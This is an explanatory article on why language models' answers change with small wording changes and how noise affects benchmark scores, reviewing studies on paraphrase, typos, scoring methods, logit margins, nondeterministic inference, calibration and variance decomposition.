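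The effects were smaller on the other two benchmarks. In SQuAD, the model has to find an answer in a passage, and the researchers told Llama to leave that answer unchanged. The SQuAD score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with grammatical changes. On AMEGA, a test of clinical reasoning scored out of 50 points per case, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points. Damaged answer options cannot explain the SQuAD losses, since the answers stayed intact, but a synonym could still have spoiled a question or its passage.

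Romanou and colleagues also replaced vocabulary, but three people rated their paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The new vocabulary lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.08 points and no open-weight model's score by more than 0.83, though GPT-5's fell by 4.83. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that poorly chosen synonyms caused much of the 7.72-point loss on MMLU.

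### The case that scoring exaggerates the effect

Hua and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the prompt template. For each benchmark, they used twelve templates that differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how they asked for the answer. The seven models were four small open-weight ones, including Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All used greedy decoding.

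The four open-weight models' multiple-choice answers were scored in two ways: by comparing the probabilities of the options, and by asking an LLM judge whether the written answer matched the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, its mean accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

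Most ARC questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. With some templates, the probabilities that the researchers compared probably no longer reflected the answer the model would have written. That is far more plausible than a different instruction causing a model that answers nine in ten questions correctly to lose its knowledge of science.

Better scoring also made the model rankings more consistent across templates. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test. On GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the order of the models on that test still depended quite a lot on the template.

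Two further checks support the objection. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, a scoring program that could recognise mathematically equal expressions written in different ways gave the same average rank correlation as the judge, 0.96. Testers can therefore avoid the problem without an LLM judge, as long as their scoring program accepts every form a correct answer can take.

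The sample that people marked to check the judge is also the best test of Hua and colleagues' conclusion. It contains one model's answers, under all twelve templates, to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks. The table shows the share of questions in each benchmark on which the verdict was the same for all twelve answers, whether right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
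|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six together | Both | 73% |

For average accuracy, these figures largely support Hua and colleagues' view that templates hardly matter. But for nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions, whether the answer was judged correct depended on the template. People judged these answers by their content, so the changes reflect real differences in correctness rather than a failure to recognise an unusual format.

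The requirement is strict. A question that the model gets right under eleven of the twelve templates is excluded, just like one it gets right under six. The table shows how many questions the template can affect, but a user who picks one template at random would see fewer unexpected answers than "48% of GPQA questions" suggests.

### What better scoring leaves in place

The two camps agree more about paraphrase than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues found small differences in average accuracy between templates once a judge scored the answers, and Romanou and colleagues found losses of about one point or less for seven of their eight models. Both teams used GPT-4o to reword the prompts, so their results cover fluent, tidy rewording. They may not apply to customers who write in a hurry or in a second language, since these customers might phrase things in ways that GPT-4o would not.

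Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding, so their results cannot show that the losses in *Brittlebench* come from scoring. Romanou and colleagues also did not use the probability method that caused most of Gemma-2's apparent swings. They let the models reason freely and told them to put the final letter inside an answer tag, and a program then read the letter from the tag.

That method can still go wrong if the model leaves out the tag, perhaps because a damaged prompt has obscured the required format. Romanou and colleagues don't say whether they counted such answers as wrong in the main results. In the reasoning experiment, they dropped every question for which their program could not find an answer. Claude without written reasoning lost an average of 2.79 points in that experiment, whereas the same three kinds of change lowered its accuracy by between 4.28 and 6.49 points in the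 main results. Missing tags may explain some of the difference, but so may the weighting, because the main results weight each benchmark equally and the reasoning experiment weights each question equally, which gives large benchmarks more influence. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects. The experiment does show that a loss of two to three points remains when only readable answers count.

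Adding the quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.48% to 21.87%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the scoring program could not read many of the model's answers. If so, the model failed to follow the format instruction, and the test shows little about its ability to answer the questions.

A similar doubt applies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Augmenting the prompt with text such as a persona or an emotional phrase raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.75% to 65.58%. The original score probably understated the model's arithmetic ability, either because the prompt led it to give some correct answers in a form that the scoring program missed or because the prompt didn't get it to work through the problem.

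Tasks with an exact check avoid these difficulties. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked thirteen models to answer short questions in a set number of words, such as eight. A program counted the words, so scoring didn't require a judge to interpret the answer or a program to find an answer letter in it. They used 100 tasks, generated three answers for each model and wording, and varied only the wording of the length requirement.

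The main analysis covers eleven of the models. They gave answers of the right length 49.5% of the time when told "Answer using exactly eight words", 39.0% when told "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and 28.9% when told "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". The worst wording, "Use no word count except eight", was tested in a second round and produced the right length in 18.7% of answers. But the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" worked as well as the plain instruction.

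Negative wording cannot be the whole explanation. In a comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the success rate by 18.2 points. On a different task, producing data in a strict format, the "avoid" wording gave the best results of the three wordings Zhan and colleagues tried.

Zhan and colleagues asked five people what the instructions meant, since some of the sentences could seem awkward. All five agreed that both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than eight words" required exactly eight words, yet the models succeeded 12.2 percentage points less often with the second. When the instructions allowed eight to twelve words, the models succeeded much more often and the wording mattered less. Across six models, the success rate was 89.4% with the plain version and 80.6% with the "avoid" version.

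This experiment measures whether a model follows an instruction, and accuracy on exam questions may be steadier. But it does show that loose scoring doesn't account for all prompt sensitivity. The effect of rewording here is several times larger than that of paraphrase on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it alters the wording of the requirement instead of the text around it. A reworded instruction is more likely to break software that depends on the exact form of a model's output than one would expect from exam scores.

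### Whether newer models are steadier

There are some signs of improvement. Llama 3.3-70B lost 4.23 points on average over the four groups of changes in *Brittlebench*, compared with 5.72 for Llama 3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size. The newer model improved mostly on padding and augmentation, and did slightly worse on word-level changes, losing 7.49 points compared with 7.08.

A model's size does not reliably predict how sensitive it is to prompt changes. Among the three Qwen models, the one with 32 billion parameters was the steadiest, but the one with 8 billion did worse than the one with 4 billion because quotation marks affected it so strongly. Kostić and colleagues found that when synonyms replaced the original words, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is partly explained by small models scoring close to the 25% expected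 from guessing, since their scores cannot fall much further. Llama 3.2-1B, for example, scored 25.7% and lost less than one point.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) measured how random changes to words affected seven models, and its results contrast with those from MMLU. Accuracy fell by 35.68% for Gemma-2-2B and by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano, the least affected. A model from Google's Gemini line lost 22.30%, so commercial products are not guaranteed to be stable. These losses are relative to each model's original accuracy, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20% here but as ten points in the other studies.

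The accuracy of models released in 2026 can still depend heavily on the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied how models apply legal rules, using a standard prompt with worked examples. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five classification tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. GPT-5.4 recovered with a simpler prompt that left out the examples, so the researchers attribute its low scores to the format and draw no conclusions about its ability. A comparison using only the standard prompt would have suggested that GPT-5.4 was bad at these tasks. Removing the examples is a bigger change than correcting punctuation, but it doesn't change the correct answers.

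Zhan and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off). Opus 4.8 was the best at producing the requested number of words under the plain instruction. Under "Use no word count except eight", it fell to fifth, and the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Overall, 24.1% of model pairs with a clear order under both wordings swapped places.

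*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, tested whether rewording prompts changed how often four models made a particular choice. It found no reliable shift in any of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and two other models screened the new versions, leaving 262. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate went from 14.69% to 11.74%, a difference that chance could explain.

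*AlienBench* (2026) tested models released in the second half of 2026 by asking for a creature from another planet in six wordings and scoring how novel their ideas were. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.80 and 4.50 with five of the wordings and 6.57 with the sixth, which asked it to "picture" an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. Each score is an average of only ten responses, so some of this variation is probably chance. The request also has no correct answer, and "organism" may reasonably suggest stranger things than "creature". The results show that the newest models still respond to wording in open-ended tasks, but not whether their accuracy has become steadier.

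Developers can reduce this sensitivity through training. When a model learns from several phrasings of the same example, each phrasing calls for a slightly different adjustment to the model's parameters. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings called for adjustments in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out when averaged. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating the model nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of overall accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy without reliably reducing that variation. A developer who looks only at the benchmark average could therefore choose a method that improves the score but leaves the model's answers changing with the phrasing.

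## Why a small change to the prompt can change the answer

A language model processes differently worded prompts as different sequences of tokens, even when they mean the same thing. Its training does not guarantee that it will assign the same probabilities to the possible answers in each case. A difference in these probabilities is more likely to change the answer when the leading answers were almost equally probable to begin with.

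### Changed tokens and biased examples

A typo can change more of the input than it appears to. A tokenizer may have a single token for "number" but split "nubmer" into pieces such as "n", "ub" and "mer" (an invented split, since tokenizers differ). The model then receives three pieces that rarely occur together instead of one familiar token. Replacing "number" with "figure" may change only one token. This probably helps explain why word-level damage did more harm than paraphrases in *Brittlebench*.

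Punctuation marks are tokens too. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports accuracy for 30 choices of a single character in the prompt. Llama 3.1-8B scored 74.94% on ARC-Challenge with an exclamation mark and 34.97% with a question mark. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1-70B scored between 79% and 81.5% with 29 of the characters, which would have given a tester no reason to expect the 65.03% it scored with the question mark.

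Worked examples bias the model towards answers that appear often or last, as Zhao and colleagues described. Such a bias can act like a constant added to one answer's logit. If the last worked example ends with "B", the logit for B might be 0.4 higher on every question that follows.

### How the margin decides whether an answer flips

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A with a logit of 2.0 and B with a logit of 1.8. At temperature 1, softmax depends only on the difference between them, called the margin:

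p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

Greedy decoding therefore picks A. If a rewording raises B's logit by 0.4, B leads by 0.2, so the probabilities swap and greedy decoding picks B. The table applies the same shift to wider margins.

| A's lead over B | Probability of A before | Probability of A after | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | Changes to B |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | Still A |
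| 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | Still A |

Under greedy decoding, the answer changes only when the shift is larger than the margin. Sampling has no such threshold, so the same shift changes the item success rate by ten percentage points in the first row and by 0.3 percentage points in the last.

Narrow margins would explain why, in Hua and colleagues' human-marked sample, the template affected the verdict on far more GPQA Diamond questions than ARC-Challenge ones. When a model can barely separate the options on a hard science question, a small change to the prompt can switch its answer. A wide margin shows that an answer is hard to change, but the answer may still be wrong.

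### How one token can redirect a long answer

A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, but a reply to a customer may contain hundreds. Suppose a customer asks for a refund one day after the deadline, and "Unfortunately" and "Certainly" are almost equally likely as the first word of the reply. The reply will most likely refuse the refund if it starts with "Unfortunately" and grant it if it starts with "Certainly". A rewording that slightly changes the probabilities for the first token can therefore reverse the decision, even if one token is far more likely than the others at every later step.

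Longer answers also have more places where a change can occur. If a rewording had a 1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a 200-token reply would have an 87% chance of at least one changed token. Many of these changes are harmless, such as "large" instead of "big". Longer answers can also help. In *Brittlebench*, Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less accuracy to damaged prompts when it wrote out its reasoning.

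Some tests hide this effect. A tester can feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and compare the probabilities it gives those tokens under two prompts. Sadrieh points out that this puts the model back on the correct text after every token, so differences can't build up. The model may look consistent in this test and still write different answers when it continues from its own output.

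Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, found that accuracy varied more with the prompt's format when the model wrote its answer than when they ranked the answer options by the probability the model gave each one. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation in accuracy across formats was about 16 percentage points with written answers and 1.5 with ranking. Hua and colleagues, testing the same model, found that written answers gave much steadier results than ranking did.

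The scoring probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Seleznyov and colleagues counted a written answer as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly after some tidying. Hua and colleagues used an LLM judge that accepted other forms of the answer. Seleznyov and colleagues also put two worked examples in the same format as the question in every prompt, which may have made the ranking more reliable. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model's choice is less stable when it writes its answer.

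### The Taylor-expansion account

The margin example simply assumed a shift of 0.4. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain what limits the size of the shift. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the last of them. Liu and Chu treat the log probability of the correct answer as a function of the hidden state at a given layer. They approximate this function by a straight line near one prompt's hidden state, which is known as a first-order Taylor expansion:

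log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here y is the answer token, h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for the two prompts, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in h₀. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then sets an upper limit on the change, as far as the approximation holds:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

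In words, the change can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the hidden states.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let g be (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If a rewording moves the hidden state by (1.5, 2), a distance of 2.5, the log probability rises by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.25, which equals the limit of 0.5 × 2.5. If it moves the hidden state by (2, −1.5), the distance is the same, but the log probability doesn't change, because 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. A low limit would therefore guarantee steady probabilities, but they can also be steady when the limit is high.

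A low limit on how much a rewording can change an answer's log probability would be valuable for verification. If the limit is b, a rewording can change the margin between two answers by at most 2b, so an answer that leads by more than 2b will stay ahead. But Liu and Chu describe the limits they measured as excessively high.

Liu and Chu tested 11 open-weight models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between two templates' hidden states grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models don't cluster prompts with the same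 meaning in this way, and so have to learn each wording separately.

The distances in this comparison are not on the same scale. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so part of the growth may come from the hidden states getting longer. A Taylor approximation is also reliable only when the two points are close together, but the main finding is that the hidden states end up far apart.

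Liu and Chu also tested the explanation by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through a run. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap between the two prompts in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. A gap of 2.49 means that one prompt makes the correct answer about twelve times as probable as the other, and a gap of 0.73 means about twice as probable. The result confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, but in this kind of network it could hardly take another route. Copying one prompt's hidden state into the other's run should also bring the outputs closer whatever the cause of the sensitivity.

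The limit also rose and fell with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often two templates lead to different verdicts on the same question. Liu and Chu found this within each model family, but each family had only two or three models.

In most of the paper's comparisons, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This is consistent with the tokenisation explanation. The paper also compared replacing words with synonyms and shifting tokens out of alignment, but its main text and appendix contradict each other about which had the larger effect.

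The choice of templates raises another doubt. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:", so the next token is likely to be a letter. Others stop after the last option, and the model may begin a sentence instead. The letter's probability then falls even if the sentence gives the correct answer. Liu and Chu acknowledge that they consider only the next token, not the many steps of a longer answer. Their measure therefore can't separate a change in the answer from a change in how the reply begins. The same doubt applies to their finding that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models.

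### Why identical prompts can get different answers

Rounding can change a model's output even when the prompt stays the same and the temperature is zero. The rounding error depends on the order of the calculation. In an example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

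According to Thinking Machines, answers vary mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes with how busy it is, and that number affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Customers can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. Many engineers blame the graphics processor, which runs many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines considers this a real but secondary cause.

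The resulting shifts in the logits are usually far smaller than 0.4, but over a long answer a single near-tie between the top two tokens is enough to change the text. Thinking Machines got the same text from every run by using routines that calculate in the same order regardless of the number of requests, though this made generation slower.

These routines make a model repeatable without making it less sensitive to wording. A server that used them would always give the same greedy answer to the same prompt, but adding a comma could still change the answer, and the only way to find out would be to run the new prompt.

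### Stable answers that change with the wording

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested repeatability and wording separately. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how gene activity differed between lung tumours and lymph nodes, and ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero. One prompt asked for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes, and each model returned the same selection in all ten of its runs.

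Riasat also compared two wordings of this request. The counts below follow from the published similarity scores. The reference list contains the 20 genes with the strongest statistical evidence.

| Model | Genes in common between repeated runs | Genes in common between the two wordings | Genes in common with the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
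| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The two prompts behind Gemini's apparent extreme sensitivity have slightly different requirements. The first requires the model to use both effect size and statistical evidence, while the second requires it to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst might well return a different list for each. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent at one point but concedes elsewhere that the difference in emphasis may change the task. Sorting the table by effect size would show which list is correct for the second prompt, and so whether Gemini was right to change its answer or Claude was right to keep it.

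The reference list has a similar problem, because it ignores effect size, which the prompt asked the models to consider. Low agreement with the list is therefore not always an error. Claude made clearer errors in other tasks. When Riasat asked for every gene that passed a strict significance test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini correctly returned an empty list, but Claude listed genes. In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. These errors recurred across runs, so a tester who checked only for repeatability would have missed them.

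### Reducing sensitivity without retraining

Developers can try to cancel a shift after the model has computed its probabilities, or train the model so that rewording causes smaller shifts. Seleznyov and colleagues compared both approaches on eight open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten prompt formats.

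The most successful method, Batch Calibration, averages each answer's log probability over many questions and subtracts that average. If a format adds 0.4 to B's logit on every question, B's average log probability also rises by 0.4 relative to A's, so the subtraction cancels the shift. The method requires no training and almost no extra computation. It significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight.

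Batch Calibration can't remove a shift that differs from question to question. It also works best when the possible answers are about equally common. If 90% of a shop's customers should not get a refund, the model's tendency to answer "no refund" is mostly correct, but the method treats it as a bias and subtracts it. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one answer correct in 90% of cases. All the methods did worse, and Batch Calibration's performance fell the most.

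Another method averages the model's probabilities over several formats. This significantly reduced the spread on four models, but one bad format could lower the accuracy of the whole group. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy a great deal, but the spread fell on only one model, rose on another and did not change significantly on the other six.

On ten of the tasks, the average spread was much smaller for two larger models, at 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5-7B. On single tasks, it still reached eight to ten points for the larger models. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer lowered their averages to 1.8 and 2.8. These lower averages apply only to a product that also takes a vote on every question. The method works without access to the model's probabilities, but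 it multiplies the number of queries.

### Training on many wordings

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested whether robustness carries over to new tasks. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with other kinds of tasks. Each dataset had several human-written templates. They scored the models' answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

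Training on several templates helped the smaller models most. Llama 3.2-1B scored 0.210 on its worst test template after training on one template per dataset, and 0.363 after training on several, provided that each batch of training examples used only one template. But after every method tested, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

More elaborate methods rarely did better. CoIN trains the model to give different wordings of the same question similar hidden states, which is close to the remedy that Liu and Chu's account suggests. It succeeded when Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the hidden states after the correct answer, as in training, but the advantage almost vanished when they measured them at the end of the prompt, before any answer. The model had learned to group questions together with their answers, which doesn't help before it has produced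 an answer. PPCL, which penalises differences between the probabilities under two wordings, made the Llama models' probabilities more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones.

The two methods in Sadrieh's thesis that resolve conflicts between phrasings reduced the variation on individual examples most clearly in the two small models, where training updated every parameter. They had no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where training updated only a small set of added parameters.

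Answers that vary less aren't necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh looked at the six common-sense questions on which an ordinarily trained model's answers varied most between templates. One of the new methods made the answers identical across templates for four of the questions, but the answer to one of those four was wrong.

None of these experiments shows that prompt sensitivity is unavoidable. They cover small models and mostly short answers, and the larger models that Seleznyov and colleagues tested were much less sensitive. But developers can't simply train a model to ignore small changes, because adding "not" to a question should reverse the answer. The model has to learn which small changes matter. On tasks outside the training data, the training methods tested so far have only partly taught this.

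## Why benchmark averages stay stable while individual answers change

If rewording 100 questions turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the benchmark average stays the same even though 20 answers have changed. The average changes only when one kind of change outnumbers the other.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 13 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-4.1. They switched off random sampling and reworded questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. They then compared each question's label under the original wording with its most common label across the paraphrases. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but the label changed for up to 23% of questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using the most common label raised GPT-3.5's accuracy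 by only 0.5 points but changed the label for 16.5% of questions.

Some of these changes don't affect accuracy. On the factual tests, an answer could also count as "not attempted", and a move between "incorrect" and "not attempted" leaves the number of correct answers unchanged. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA questions right with the original wording and 6.8% by majority across wordings, so at most 15.9% of the questions, the sum of the two, can have moved into or out of "correct". The label changed for 21.8%, so at least 5.9% must have moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

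Changes in individual answers also cancel out only if enough wrong answers can become right. If a model gets 94 of 100 questions right, its six wrong answers can offset at most six right answers that become wrong. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings, and all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. Taking GPT-4.1's most common answer to each question brought its score back to 93.6%, so most of its losses were occasional failures on questions it usually got right.

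Rewording a prompt often turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, probably because the model's top answers are nearly tied. The correct answer may be slightly ahead on one question and slightly behind on another. If a test contains about as many questions of each kind, the gains and losses roughly cancel. Heavy typing errors make most questions harder, so they cause more losses than gains and the average falls.

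### Variation between items and within items

The law of total variance separates two reasons why verdicts differ. Some items are harder than others, and the model may also get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Let p(i) be the success rate of item i over repeated runs of the same prompt, n the number of items and m the average of the success rates. If a tester picks an item at random and runs it once, the variance of the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is

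m(1 − m) = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − m)² + (1/n) Σ p(i)(1 − p(i))

The first term on the right is the variance between items, and the second is the average variance within an item. We can check the formula by letting s be the average of p(i)². The first term is then s − m² and the second is m − s, so their sum is m − m² = m(1 − m).

On a two-item test, a model might always get the first item right and get the second right on 60% of runs. Its average score is 0.8, so the total variance is 0.16. The variance between items is 0.04, because each item's success rate is 0.2 away from the average. The variance within items is 0 for the first and 0.24 for the second, or 0.12 on average.

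The same formula works if p(i) is the success rate across different wordings instead of repeated runs. The second term then measures how much verdicts change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues use a similar split to estimate how much variation comes from the prompt.

### Two models that both score 80%

Model A always gets the same 80% of items right and fails the other 20%. Model B has an 80% chance of getting any item right, independently on each attempt. The table compares their results on the same 1,000 items.

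| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 80% | 80% |
| Variance between items | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance within items | 0 | 0.16 |
| Standard error of the score over repeated runs | 0 | About 1.3 points |
| Items on which two runs disagree | 0% | 32% |

The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one run and the average over many runs. For B it is the square root of 0.16/1,000, or 0.0126. Two runs of B disagree on an item when exactly one of them is right, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A tester who runs B twice can expect about 320 flips, roughly 160 in each direction, but the two scores typically differ by less than two percentage points.

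Adding items to a benchmark makes the average more stable but doesn't make the individual answers more consistent. The standard error of B's average is 4 points with 100 items and 0.4 points with 10,000, but two runs disagree on about 32% of the items in both cases.

One run can't distinguish A from B, because the total variance depends only on the average. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), a study of unstable answers about documents, makes the same point about tests that record one score per item. A tester has to run the items more than once and record the verdict on each item every time.

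Real models fall somewhere between A and B. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a geochemistry simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on 200 questions. The model got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. The overall score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across runs. If the answers varied independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most 3.5 points, but four runs are too few to show that anything besides independent variation affected the score.

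Averages can also vary a good deal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues' finding that differences in computing infrastructure made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature zero. *What the Window Does Not Contain* cites another experiment in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even with a fixed seed. Short tests are especially prone to this because independent draws alone can produce a standard error of about nine points on 30 items.

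### Polite and commanding prompts

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether politeness affects accuracy. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt, at temperature zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

For GPT-4o, switching between these openings changed the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction. If all 20 had favoured the same opening, they would have changed average accuracy over the 198 questions by 3.6 points. Because ten favoured each opening, together they changed it by only 0.4 points.

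These question-level tests don't correct for the number of questions. With 198 questions, about two would show a difference at the 1% significance level even if the opening had no effect. The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. At an overall level of 5%, it requires a difference of at least 3.66 standard errors, and 17 of the 20 listed differences are that large. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for most of them, provided that the 100 runs were independent. But at temperature zero, the variation probably comes from the provider's servers, so runs made around the same time may resemble each other.

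To compare the openings across the whole test, Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that GPT-4o got right under three standards: in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51. The differences between the polite and commanding openings were 0, 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points respectively, none of them statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the 4.0-point difference runs from about 0 to 8 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. For GPT-4o-mini, the openings differed significantly under the 51-run standard, by 6.6 points.

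The choice of standard affected the score more than politeness did. With the benchmark's usual prompt, GPT-4o got about 47% of the questions right in at least 51 of 100 runs, but only about 30% right in all 100. Meincke and colleagues point out that 30% isn't significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison is fair if the guesser picks one option per question and sticks to it, but someone who guessed afresh on each run would almost never get a question right all 100 times.

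The usual prompt also specified how to format the answer. Without that instruction, the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in at least 51 runs fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without helping the model on many more questions. However, Meincke and colleagues don't explain how they extracted answers from unformatted replies, and a scoring program that occasionally failed to recognize a correct answer would produce the same pattern.

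### How much of the noise comes from the choice of questions

Repeating a benchmark shows how much the score varies on those questions, but other questions might have given a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises when a model answers the same question differently, from data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. In the variance formula, prediction noise is the variance within questions, data noise is the variance between questions, and the total noise is their sum.

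Model A has no prediction noise, so it always gets the same score on the same 1,000 items. Its score on another 1,000 drawn from a large pool where it can answer 80% of the items would have a standard error of 1.3 points. Model B's score has the same standard error, but all of it comes from prediction noise. Running every item ten times and averaging would lower B's standard error to 0.4 points and leave A's at 1.3.

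Testers can remove some of the noise from a comparison of two models by pairing their results question by question, so that neither model benefits from easier questions. Without pairing, two models with accuracy near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. Wang calculates that pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and that also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

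Wang applied the paired method to every pair of models on many benchmarks and settings, more than 100,000 pairs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times. Some other benchmarks had only one answer per question, which is enough to estimate the total noise but not to separate it into its components.

The total noise was predictable. The variance of the difference between two models' verdicts was usually close to m(1 − m), the variance of the verdicts of one model with accuracy m. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bug-fixing tasks, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between two models with accuracy near 50%, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points on a single run could be due to chance.

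Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Similar models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so much of the variation in difficulty disappears when Wang subtracts one model's verdicts from another's. That variation remains in each model's own score, so the paired results don't mean that most models resemble B.

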